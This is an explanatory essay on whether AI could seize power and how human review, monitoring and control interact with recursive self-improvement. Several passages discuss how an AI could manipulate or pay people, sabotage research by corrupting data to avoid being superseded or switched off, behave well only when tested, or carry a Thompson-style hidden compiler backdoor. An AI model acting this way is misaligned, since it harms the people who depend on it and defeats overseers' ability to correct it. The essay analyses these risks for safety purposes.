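An AI that wanted power would need people to keep it running. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself, because people make its replacement parts and run the power stations that supply it. Its processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship.

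An AI might not have to solve this problem before taking control. Cotra, the researcher whose forecast supplied Karnofsky's inputs, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. AI systems would need to be self-sufficient to survive after killing everyone. But Cotra thinks they could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did important physical work for them.

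People may also be the cheapest workers available. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, note that building millions of robots would take years even with a perfected design. In the meantime, AI could direct human workers through phones with cameras and microphones. They roughly estimate that this could raise physical output tenfold by doubling what each worker produces, tripling firms' productivity through better organisation, and doubling the number of manual workers as office jobs disappear. They are describing economic growth rather than a takeover, but a power-seeking AI would have the same reason to use human labour before robots.

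A superintelligence with no physical means of its own would have to get people to cooperate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the Oxford Martin School that it might manipulate people into acting for it, or into letting it develop its own infrastructure. Paying people might work just as well, since few employees investigate who ultimately controls their employer. Experiments have found chatbots persuasive in conversation, but changing someone's opinion is much easier than getting millions of people to maintain a system they believe to be hostile.

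Human approval would also make an AI's actions look legitimate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments rely on citizens to comply willingly, and that elections and parliaments might survive after AI had taken over most of the real decisions. The reasoning also extends to an AI that seeks power on purpose. Suppose an AI that manages a company's purchasing wants more computers for itself. It could break into a supplier's system, but that is a crime somebody may investigate. If it instead writes a convincing business case and a director signs the order, the company owns the computers, pays the electricity bill and defends the purchase to its auditors.

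An AI might need people only for a while. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence could use human factories, robots and laboratories until it had built better ones. An AI Impacts post argues that such a plan would be hard to hide, because a cautious AI would want to test whether it could run the whole supply chain, and people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. A reader commented that the post overstates such obstacles because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's point of view.

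Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* about how long AI will need people. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes about AI and has reported on robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. He expects humanoid robots to remain fragile and expensive to repair, so a specialised machine with a human helper will be cheaper for most jobs. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical automation to start later than an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly. If AI never improved itself, physical automation would presumably take longer still, and any AI that gained power would need people for longer.

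### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

A power-seeking AI might also choose not to improve itself because its successor might not share its goals, as AlexMennen argued. Salib (2024) develops this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He thinks such an AI would fear its successor much as people fear advanced AI. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

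Salib explains why an AI may fail to avoid the danger even if it trains its successor on the same task. Suppose a company rewards an AI for making paperclips, and the AI learns to value something slightly different, bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and learns to value casting. The company would call this an improvement, but the successor would take metal that the original AI wanted to bend. Like the agent that kept going to the coin's old spot, an AI in one experiment Salib cites learned to collect scarce keys for opening chests, and kept collecting them when it had more than it could use.

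Even an exact copy of an AI may be a threat to the original. If the original's goal is to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself, the copy competes with it for the same metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on whether it first becomes able to improve itself, to recognise the risk from a successor, or to align the successor with its own goals. Salib expects it to recognise the risk first, since most people can follow the argument but very few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. Such an AI would wait until it could align its successor. If alignment were the easiest of the three, the AI could improve itself without that risk, but people would probably have solved alignment too.

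Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AIs could decide. Companies now report that AI does much of their AI research, and progress has not levelled off. This is some evidence against his prediction, but today's models may lack stable goals to protect or the means to obstruct their developers.

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, ranks people by strength from 0 to 1 and lets anyone take everything that a weaker person owns. An AI that wants to make paperclips starts at strength 0 and can buy more. If it buys strength *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*), it ends up with:

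resources held by everyone weaker than *y* − *c*(*y*)

For example, suppose people own one unit of resources in equal shares, so that an AI with strength *y* can take an amount *y*. If gaining that strength uses *y*²/4 of resources, the AI does best at *y* = 1, where it takes everything, uses a quarter to gain strength and has three quarters left for paperclips. If gaining strength uses four times as much, *y*², the AI does best at *y* = ½, where it takes everything from the weaker half of humanity and nothing from the rest. So the resources needed to gain strength affect how much the AI takes, even before the model includes successors.

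Gans then supposes that the paperclip AI can gain power only by switching on a separate AI that specialises in gaining it. The specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI, and because its purpose is to accumulate power, it would take everything and no paperclips would get made. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It can still use AIs that specialise in research, because they do not gain power over it.

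This result depends on two strong assumptions, which Salib identifies but does not share. The first is that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in gaining power. Gans defends this assumption by comparing it to the division of labour, but concedes that the danger returns if a single system can grow more powerful and keep its original goals. The second is that the AI cannot align the specialist. Gans argues that even a specialist ordered to hand over what it gains could never be certain it had gathered enough power, so it might never stop.

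Gans and Salib also draw different conclusions about safety. Gans concludes that the AI stays powerless, has to trade for what it wants and cannot make people worse off. But his AI starts with no power. An AI that people had already trained to break into computer networks would not need a specialist. In his own model, an AI stronger than everyone takes everything. Salib says an AI that never improves itself could still hack, deceive people or control weapons.

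Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research, by corrupting data or adding bugs to code, to stop people from building something more dangerous. They would also have a selfish motive, because people tend to switch off old models when better ones arrive. Researchers would still choose the experiments and sign off on the results, but the AIs would decide which experiments succeeded. People would then have lost control to systems that were trying to prevent further improvement.

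### When dependence gives people bargaining power

An AI that needs people can also be vulnerable to them. If the staff of power stations and chip factories refused to work, the AI would eventually fail. How strong that threat is depends partly on how many workers the AI needs. If it needs 90,000 of 100,000 qualified workers, it fails once slightly more than 10% refuse. If it needs only 1,000, more than 99% have to refuse.

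In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss how few people AI systems could come to need. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions. She worries that if thousands or hundreds were enough, an AI could rely on a few people it had persuaded or coerced into helping. Lee thinks many more than thousands will remain necessary because a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile. He also doubts that people would put up with a society in which AI made the decisions and told them what to do through earpieces.

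But people can refuse only if they notice that something is wrong. The operator of a power station cannot tell from the demand for electricity what an AI is computing. Bostrom expects a superintelligent system to anticipate that people might switch it off and to take precautions, which would presumably include seeming trustworthy. The lender's case is a series of decisions that each seemed sensible, with no plot to discover.

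People must also agree to act. Workers spread across many countries are harder for an AI to coerce, but they also find it harder to organise. Anyone who walks out alone loses a wage and may be replaced. Governments have a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. People also would not all be on the same side, since users have already campaigned for a company to bring back a model it had retired.

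People must also be able to withstand the effects of stopping an AI. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in an interview with Hulme in *When AI Takes Over*, asked whether anyone had tried pulling the plug on the internet or the stock market. He said some machines are already too widely distributed or too essential to switch off. Refusing to make new chips would weaken an AI only slowly, because existing chips last for years. Cutting its electricity would work at once but would also end whatever the AI was doing for hospitals and food suppliers.

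Bargaining power between people and an AI system depends on which can manage longer without the other. People can preserve theirs by keeping staff who know how to work without the AI and equipment that runs without it. A lender that still had 200 trained loan officers could switch off its AI system immediately. But those officers cost money every year, and competition gives every firm a reason to let them go. Gradual dependence could therefore leave people with little leverage over a misaligned AI that appeared later, even if no AI had sought power before then.

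Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using trade to make mutual dependence more stable. They would let AIs sign contracts, own property and sue for harm. Humans and AIs could then profit from many small deals and would lose those profits if they fought, although Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still happen. The proposal is meant to secure peace rather than control, and an AI with enforceable property rights might be harder to correct or shut down. Grace identified AI systems' inability to keep what they earn as one obstacle to takeover, and the proposal would remove it.

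## Models of an improvement loop with people in it

People need time to notice that an AI system is faulty and to agree on what to do about it. A loop that produces a new system every few days leaves little time to find a fault in the previous one. This is the strongest reason to worry about recursive self-improvement, even if people could lose control without it.

### The argument from speed

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the problem using the example of the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, when the products of fission break down. If the immediate neutrons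 had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The 14 doublings would then have taken 1.4 seconds instead of 28 minutes, too fast for anyone to push a control rod back in.

Yudkowsky uses the reactor as a simple example of a self-amplifying process, not as evidence about AI. It shows how a small delay can determine whether people can steer such a process. He adds that AI is harder to manage because it might work around whatever was slowing it down, whereas uranium bricks do not push the control rod back out.

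Human thinking is one source of delay in AI research. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next nine, and the one after that four and a half. The total would approach 36 months, when computers would become infinitely fast. Yudkowsky does not believe the figure, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than new chips. But he thinks research would go much faster if researchers could speed themselves up. He estimates that physics allows thought at least a million times faster than a brain's. At a million times, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds. He asks at what stage AI would begin to outrun governments, which react in weeks or months, and individuals, who react in minutes or seconds.

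In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with a 24-hour deadline they would have taken a different and much riskier course. Since people would not speed up along with technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the change to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

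Rapid progress does not have to come from a closed loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would keep accelerating. This would require each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance. If one generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, but that generation achieved only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress would soon slow down. Even without such a loop, they estimate that total AI research effort could grow about a hundred-billion-fold in a decade through larger training runs, better algorithms and more chips. If they are right, AI could advance too fast for human institutions to keep up while people were still building it.

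### What it takes for growth to run away

Claims that AI progress will "explode" can mean quite different things. The philosopher Toby Ord sorts them out with mathematics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes some measure of AI capability, *A*, and distinguishes:

- exponential growth, in which *A* rises by the same percentage in every equal period, such as 10% a month
- faster-than-exponential growth, in which the percentage itself keeps rising past every fixed level
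- singular growth, in which *A* passes every finite level before some fixed date

Singular growth is the most extreme form of faster-than-exponential growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Something would stop the process first, but a model of singular growth could still describe much of the increase before then.

Economists often model the loop with the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ, where *A* is capability and *k* is a constant. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is even slightly more than 1, growth is singular, meaning that *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. The equation allows nothing in between, so any evidence of faster-than-exponential growth looks like evidence of a coming singularity. Ord shows that this implication comes from the choice of equation. Under d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, for example, growth is faster than exponential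 but *A* is finite on every date.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, although a real loop moves in steps. A new model cannot help to build its successor until somebody, or something, has finished training it. Ord therefore works with generation time, writing *T*₁ for the time the first trip round the loop takes, *T*₂ for the next, and so on. He proves that growth is singular exactly when both of these are true:

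- *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … adds up to a finite time
- the gains in *A*, added over all generations, have no upper limit

The proof rests on each generation adding only a finite amount to *A*. *A* can therefore pass every finite level by a given date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it. This requires generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. If the generations take a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. If they take half a year, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, the total never exceeds one year, so infinitely many generations can fit within it.

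The size of each improvement matters little to whether growth becomes singular. Growth can be singular even if each pass through the loop adds only one unit of capability, provided generation times shrink fast enough. If every pass takes at least a week, growth cannot be singular, even if each system is a billion times more capable than the last. Accelerating growth does not show that a singularity is coming either. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would be about 310 times higher after a year, but growth would not be singular.

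Ord thinks generation time will probably reach a minimum. Engineers may need decades to replace the technology that prints today's most advanced chips, and better methods for the main phase of training take months. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. He thinks growth will likely accelerate as machines replace human work, settle into a very fast exponential, and eventually level off.

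### A review that always takes 30 days

A human step can set a minimum time for each generation. In a hypothetical company, AI systems need 90 days to design, train and test a successor. Each successor works twice as fast, so the machine work takes 45 days in the next generation and 22.5 in the one after. The company then requires a person to spend 30 days reviewing each system before it can help build another.

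| Generation | Machine work | Finished without review | Generation time with review | Finished with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | day 90 | 120 days | day 120 |
| 2 | 45 days | day 135 | 75 days | day 195 |
| 3 | 22.5 days | day 157.5 | 52.5 days | day 247.5 |
| 5 | 5.6 days | day 174 | 35.6 days | day 324 |
| 10 | 4.2 hours | day 179.8 | 30.2 days | day 480 |
| 20 | 15 seconds | just before day 180 | 30 days | day 780 |

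Without the review, the company finishes all generations, however many there are, within 180 days. With the review, ten generations take about 480 days and each takes at least 30, so growth cannot be singular. But if each system is twice as capable as the last, capability still ends up doubling about every 30 days, or growing roughly 4,600-fold a year.

The review also becomes harder to justify as the machines get faster. In the tenth generation they finish their part in about four hours and then wait a month for a person. A company with rivals could respond by shortening the review. If review time also halved with each generation, all the generations would again fit into a fixed period, this time 240 days, and the person reviewing the twentieth system would have five seconds. Alternatively, the company could let the machines run through ten generations and have a person review and sign off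 on only the last, which would take 210 days in total.

A waiting rule therefore has to specify what people must review and how much may change between reviews. The 14-day wait that Amodei announced for Anthropic is a similar minimum and, on its own, would allow 26 generations a year. Ord mentions another restriction, a limit on how much capability may increase each month. He also warns that ruling out singular growth does not make progress safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year.

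### How much of the work gets faster

A simple formula gives the overall speed-up when machines accelerate only part of a project. Let *p* be the share of the project's original time that goes on the accelerated work, and let *s* be the number of times faster that work becomes. The rest still takes 1 − *p* of the original time, and the accelerated part now takes *p*/*s*, so:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

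Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share accelerated (*p*) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making the machines ten times faster again barely speeds up the whole project when *p* is 0.5, but makes it more than five times faster when *p* is 0.99. The last few human tasks matter a great deal, because cutting their share of the original time from 10% to 1% raises the upper limit on the speedup from 10 to 100. In the imaginary company's first generation, machine work takes 90 of the 120 days, so *p* is 0.75 and that generation can become at most four times faster, however fast the machines are.

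The share of code that AI writes is not a measure of *p*. Suppose writing code takes 20 days of a 100-day research project, and the other 80 are spent choosing experiments, waiting for training runs and interpreting results. If AI writes 90% of the code ten times faster, *p* is only 0.18 and the project speeds up about 1.2 times. The share of code can also understate what AI contributes, since a system that picked better experiments might save weeks without writing any code. Finding out how much AI accelerates research at a company such as Anthropic therefore requires measuring how long the research takes.

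### People who supervise from outside the loop

The 30-day review slows the loop because everything waits for it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people can supervise AI research without holding it up. He distinguishes participation, which means doing work inside the loop and can cause delay, from guidance and monitoring, which can happen alongside the work. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching what information and computing power the systems use, and what their products can do, so that people can step in.

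Drexler also argues that rapid improvement needs no self-modifying agent. AI development consists of many separate tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building tests and designing chips. Specialised AI services could take over these tasks one at a time, and developers would replace each service when a better one became available. AI would then be improving AI without any single system rewriting itself. This is much closer than seed AI to how companies now build successor systems.

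The presence of people is weak evidence of how fast a loop is running. A monitor outside the loop could have more control than someone who signs every release, if she understood what she saw and could stop the work. But she would have trouble keeping up. If generation time fell to four hours and stayed there, a monitor who checked once a week would see about one system in forty. Drexler expects other AI systems to help with monitoring, but people would then need some way to check those systems.

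Drexler is fairly confident that leaders will keep the most important decisions for themselves. Speed matters so much in missile defence or financial trading that people may have to let machines act. Strategy usually allows more time, and an AI able to make excellent decisions could offer people excellent options instead. Even in a hurry, he writes, a leader could scan the options and make a quick gut choice. That would preserve her authority on paper, but, much like the loan officer with 48 seconds for each application, she would have no time to find out which options the AI had left out.

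Drexler's case for safety depends partly on keeping services separate and focused on narrow tasks. Companies in 2026 use general-purpose models for many parts of AI research, so a flaw in one model could affect tasks that he expected different systems to do. He also accepts that advanced AI services could help somebody build a dangerous agent, but neither problem refutes his point about speed.

### Limiting what a system knows and can do

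If supervisors may fall behind, another approach is to restrict what the system could do in the meantime. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, thinks this matters more than limiting intelligence. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks down a system's ability to affect the world as follows:

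competence = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

*I* stands for intelligence, *K* for relevant knowledge, and *C* for control, meaning the actions that a system has the permission and the means to take. Each runs from 0 to 1. The term *IKC* covers discovering something new and using it, *KC* covers following a known recipe, and *C* alone covers the harm that a powerful but ignorant ruler can do. Every term contains *C*, so a system that cannot act has no effect, however intelligent it is.

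A system with *I* and *K* at 0.5 and *C* at 0.1 has a total of 0.175. Doubling its intelligence raises the total to 0.2, while raising its control to 0.5 instead gives 0.875.

These numbers illustrate the claim but do not support it, because the formula already assumes the conclusion. Intelligence appears in only one of the three terms and cannot exceed 1, so going from none to the maximum cannot raise the total by more than half. Luuk describes the formula as an accounting device, not a calibrated law. The formula also leaves out how the quantities affect each other. A more intelligent system may be better at finding security holes or persuading people to give it access, and would then gain control as well.

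Luuk also derives a limit on how much intelligence can speed up discovery. In his model, a searcher tests ideas one at a time. With probability *β*, which stands for intelligence, it picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a share *r* of the ideas are good. The chance that its next test succeeds is therefore:

*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

When good ideas are very rare, this is close to *β*. A searcher with *β* = 0.9 can therefore be at most nine times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1. In Luuk's simulations it was from 1.8 times as fast, when good ideas were common, to 8.9 times as fast.

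He then added ten compulsory approval delays to a simulated search in a digital setting. The stronger searcher took 4.9 times as long and the weaker one 1.6 times as long, so the stronger one still finished first, but its advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The delays slowed the stronger searcher proportionally more because it had been wasting so little time, much as a 30-day review matters most when the machine work takes only hours.

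The limit of nine depends on several assumptions:

- Every test takes the same time, whoever runs it.
- The share of good ideas stays the same throughout.
- Intelligence cannot exceed 1, and a searcher's intelligence never changes.

Luuk argues that his simulation captures self-improvement on a small scale, because some discoveries open up new ideas to test. But the searcher never gets better at choosing ideas or faster at testing them, so nothing in the model corresponds to Ord's falling generation time. The limit also depends on the value of *β* for a human researcher, which nobody has measured. If it were 0.009, the limit would be 100 times, and in the digital simulation without delays the stronger searcher was about 55 times faster.

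The assumption about test time is reasonable for drug trials, where doctors may wait years for results, but weaker elsewhere. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could shorten later tests, and that software experiments run at the speed of computers. Much AI research consists of such experiments, although large training runs still take time. Yudkowsky adds that most laboratories close at night while their researchers sleep, which suggests that human thought, not equipment, sets the pace in most fields. Telescopes and particle accelerators are exceptions, because their operators schedule every minute.

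Luuk's practical advice does not depend on the speed limit being right. He recommends giving AI systems as few permissions as possible, keeping critical knowledge in separate places, and requiring independent approval, backed by physical keys, for the most dangerous actions. These measures would apply equally to a system built by people and to one that had improved itself. They fail if the system can get around the approval process and act before anyone responds. Luuk grants that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, control of this kind is futile and only alignment is left. He doubts that every complex system has such a flaw, but the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 results on network attacks make it harder to rule out.

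### What a reviewer needs besides time

Luuk's approval gates only ever delay the searcher, because nobody at a gate says no. The 30-day review has the same gap. To fill it, suppose that each of the imaginary company's systems has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden fault. The reviewer notices a fault with probability *d*, and if she notices it, she succeeds in blocking the system with probability *b*. If the company repairs whatever she blocks, the chance that at least one fault gets through in ten generations is:

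1 − (1 − 0.05 × (1 − *db*))¹⁰

| Reviewer | *d* | *b* | Chance that a fault gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot understand the system | 0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Understands it, but her employer overrules her | 0.9 | 0 | 40% |
| Understands a little and can refuse | 0.2 | 0.9 | 34% |
| Understands it well and can refuse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9% |

One missed fault could affect every later system, since Ord points out that a misaligned system might deliberately corrupt its successors. The formula does not include the length of the review, so a longer review lowers the risk only if it makes the reviewer more likely to find a fault or to succeed in rejecting the work. If she cannot understand the work or cannot reject it, longer reviews add 300 days over ten generations and the risk stays at 40%, unless someone else uses the extra time to find what she missed.

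## The record of computers designing computers

Chip engineers have used computers to design faster computers since the 1950s, and for decades no one has been able to check all of the machines' work by hand. This is probably the longest-running improvement loop that includes people, so it offers some evidence about how fast such a loop grows and what happens to the people in it. For most of that time, the machines ran ordinary programs that each did one job.

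### How software took over chip design

In the early 1950s, draftsmen at IBM drew each computer's circuits on paper, and engineers marked later changes by hand. As the machines grew, the drawings became harder to keep accurate. *Design Automation in IBM* (Case, Correia and colleagues, 1981), a history that IBM published, describes a 1958 program that kept track of the changes. According to *Inside IBM EDA* (Gangal, 2012), engineers also used an early computer, the IBM 704, to check the logical equations that specified how a new machine should behave.

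Programs soon made design choices as well as keeping records. For IBM's first transistor computers, an engineer specified which pins had to connect, and a program worked out the wiring and produced instructions for a machine that attached about 800 wires to each panel. Engineers could overrule any wire the program chose. Electronics World's *Computer Designed PC Boards* (1969) distinguishes computer-aided design, in which the computer does bookkeeping and drafting, from design automation, in which software makes decisions such as where components go. It describes simple circuit boards as easy to lay out and check by hand, but recommends computers for boards with many layers.

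Figures from Case and colleagues show how each generation of machines helped to produce the next:

| Technology | Logic circuits in a typical large processor | Example | Computers that ran the design software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on cards | 9,000 | IBM 7094 II | IBM 704 and 705 |
| Small modules and early chips | 90,000 | IBM 3033 | IBM 7094 and System/360 |
| Chips with hundreds of circuits | 460,000 | IBM 3081 | System/370 |

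IBM's engineers used the older 704 and 705 to design the 7094 generation, then used the 7094 to help design its successors. Case and colleagues write that the growth of computer systems was "made possible by the use of computers themselves".

Simulation replaced much prototyping. IBM's simulators calculated whether each part of a circuit would output a 0 or a 1, so engineers could find mistakes before building the hardware. SPICE, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, calculated voltages and currents for the same purpose. By 1966, James Koford's team at IBM could also draw a circuit on a screen, then have software check it and convert it into patterns for manufacturing, according to the Computer History Museum's *1966*.

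A commercial industry grew up around such programs. EEJournal dates it from 6 May 1964, when Marie and Pat Pistilli opened the workshop that is now the Design Automation Conference. EEJournal's *A Brief and Personal History of EDA, Part 2* recounts that the first leading companies sold systems that replaced the drafting table. In the 1980s Cadence and Synopsys began selling logic synthesis, in which an engineer describes what a circuit should do and a program chooses the logic gates to do it.

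The human share of wiring work shrank over time. In the 1960s, IBM's programs for wiring circuit boards sometimes left up to a fifth of the connections for people to finish. By 1981 they completed at least 96% of the connections on most chips in one or two hours of computer time, and engineers added the rest by hand.

Testing circuits had already become too large a task for people. A circuit with *n* inputs and *m* memory elements has 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ possible states. With 20 inputs and 30 memory elements, that is about 10¹⁵, and a machine testing a million a second would need 36 years. IBM's programs searched for small sets of tests that would reveal most faults, but they worked poorly on circuits with memory. The company therefore told its engineers to design chips that the test programs could handle. Case and colleagues add that, by 1981, the quality of the design software sometimes limited how much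 of a new chip's capacity engineers could use.

Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, in *EDA in IBM*, follow the company's design tools from chips with four circuits in the late 1960s to a module with a billion transistors. Three well-known processors give an idea of what this growth did to human checking:

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Time to look at each one for a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 38 minutes |
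| Intel Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | 5 months of full-time work |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 208 billion | 29,000 years of full-time work |

### One chip from specification to factory

A modern AI processor such as Blackwell goes through roughly these steps:

| Step | What people decide | What software does | Could a person do or check it by hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the chip is for, and its speed, power and cost | Predicts how fast it will run sample programs | People can write it but could not calculate the predictions |
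| Logic description | How the parts work, in a language much like program code | Flags mistakes and writes some of the code | Yes, one part at a time |
| Simulation and proof | What counts as correct, and when to stop testing | Runs the tests and proves some properties | Only a tiny sample |
| Logic synthesis | Targets for speed, size and power | Chooses the gates | Only for small circuits |
| Placement and wiring | Where some of the largest blocks go | Places everything else and routes the wires | No |
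| Final checks | Which warnings they can safely ignore | Checks timing, spacing and whether the layout matches the logic | Only individual warnings |
| Preparing the factory's patterns | When to release the design | Adjusts the patterns to allow for the way light spreads | No |
| Testing finished chips | Which faults to accept | Generates the tests and sorts the chips | No |

People still decide what the chip is for and when it is ready, but from logic synthesis onwards, nobody reads the whole design. The engineer who releases it to the factory can stop the project by refusing, but almost everything she knows about the layout comes from reports written by software.

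Engineers have some protection from mistakes in design software because one program usually checks another's work. After logic synthesis, a separate program tries to prove that the gates behave exactly as specified in the engineers' description. IBM had an early version of this by 1981. The check can catch mistakes made by the synthesis program, but if the description itself is wrong, a chip with the same mistake will pass.

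### The Pentium division fault

The Pentium, which Intel released in 1993, divided numbers faster than its predecessor because it worked out two binary digits of an answer at a time instead of one. At each step it looked up what to do next in a built-in table, whose entries were −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Five entries that should have been 2 were 0.

Most divisions never reached these five entries, but 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 did. The correct answer is about 1.33382045, but the Pentium gave 1.33373907. Multiplying the Pentium's answer by 3,145,727 gives a number 256 lower than 4,195,835.

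That check is easy only for someone who tries the right numbers. *Byte* magazine estimated that the chip got about one in nine billion random divisions wrong, so a million random tests would have had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of finding the fault. Intel could not have tested every case either. At the precision most scientific programs use, there are about 2 × 10³¹ pairs of digit patterns to divide, and testing them all at a billion a second would take more than 600 trillion years.

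*Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) recounts how the fault became public after the number theorist Thomas Nicely got wrong results while studying twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13. Nicely had recently added a Pentium to a group of older computers when he noticed inconsistencies in June 1994, but he needed until October to rule out his own program and the rest of his hardware. Intel had reportedly found the fault by June too, and had begun to correct it in new chips without telling customers. It called the fault "an extremely minor technical problem", but after weeks of bad publicity it offered to replace every affected chip, at a cost of $475 million.

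Intel blamed a script that had copied the table into the chip's design. Shirriff, who took a Pentium apart and photographed its circuits, doubts this. He found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and suspects the designers made a mathematical mistake. The chip chooses a table entry using an estimate from a small adding circuit, and he thinks they misjudged how the estimate would affect which entries they needed.

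The two explanations call for different checks. If the script lost the entries, comparing the finished chip with the intended table would have exposed the fault. If the designers had left them out of the intended table, that comparison would have shown no fault, and a check would have had to start from the rules of arithmetic instead of Intel's specification.

After a fault got past both people and machines, the chip industry made much more use of such checks, known as formal verification, in which software proves that a circuit gives the right result for every possible input. This was sensible, since no number of human reviewers could have covered all the cases. It made chips more reliable but also increased people's dependence on software.

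Nicely caught the fault because he could compare his Pentium with computers of a different design. The chip also made the same mistake every time, whether or not anyone was testing it. An AI system that behaved well during tests and badly afterwards would be much harder to catch this way.

### Compilers that compile themselves

The loop is more literal in software. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile itself.

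Suppose the programmers of such a compiler find a way to make every program it produces run in 80% of its previous time. They add the method to the compiler's own code and compile that code repeatedly. For simplicity, assume that using the method takes no extra work.

| Compilation | Compiler doing the work | Time it takes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The old one | 100 seconds | A compiler that produces faster programs but is no faster itself |
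| Second | The result of the first | 100 seconds | A compiler that is faster too |
| Third | The result of the second | 80 seconds | An exact copy |

From then on, the compiler only reproduces itself. It applies the method faster but is no better at inventing new ones, so further progress needs a programmer with another idea.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang uses such compilers as an analogy for AI in his *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. He argues that this kind of improvement soon levels off. In *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Olsen describes the essay as an argument against the idea of an intelligence explosion.

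Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, but he agrees with Chiang about compilers. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares a compiler that speeds itself up to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys one $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. That person's income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. It would compound only if they kept reinvesting what they earned. The two writers' disagreement about AI is over whether it could keep finding new ideas for improving itself, which a compiler cannot do.

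The programmer cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, thinks they could, because even a very small gain adds up if a system can repeat it many times, and because developers can make a model more capable by giving it more computing power, without understanding how it works. Both points are fair, but the first assumes that the gains would keep coming, which is disputed. The second is well supported, though more computing power depends on chip factories and power stations, which a program cannot expand by rewriting itself.

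cowtrix also thinks the analogy contains a warning that Chiang missed. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to hide a secret way into a computer inside a compiler. The altered compiler adds the secret entrance whenever it compiles the login program. Whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it adds the instructions for doing both. The programmer can then delete every trace from the code that people read, and each new compiler will still inherit the trick. A reviewer could approve every line of the code and have no idea what the compiler does. One defence is to compile the same code with an unrelated compiler and compare the results, much as Nicely compared his Pentium with other computers.

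### What AI has added

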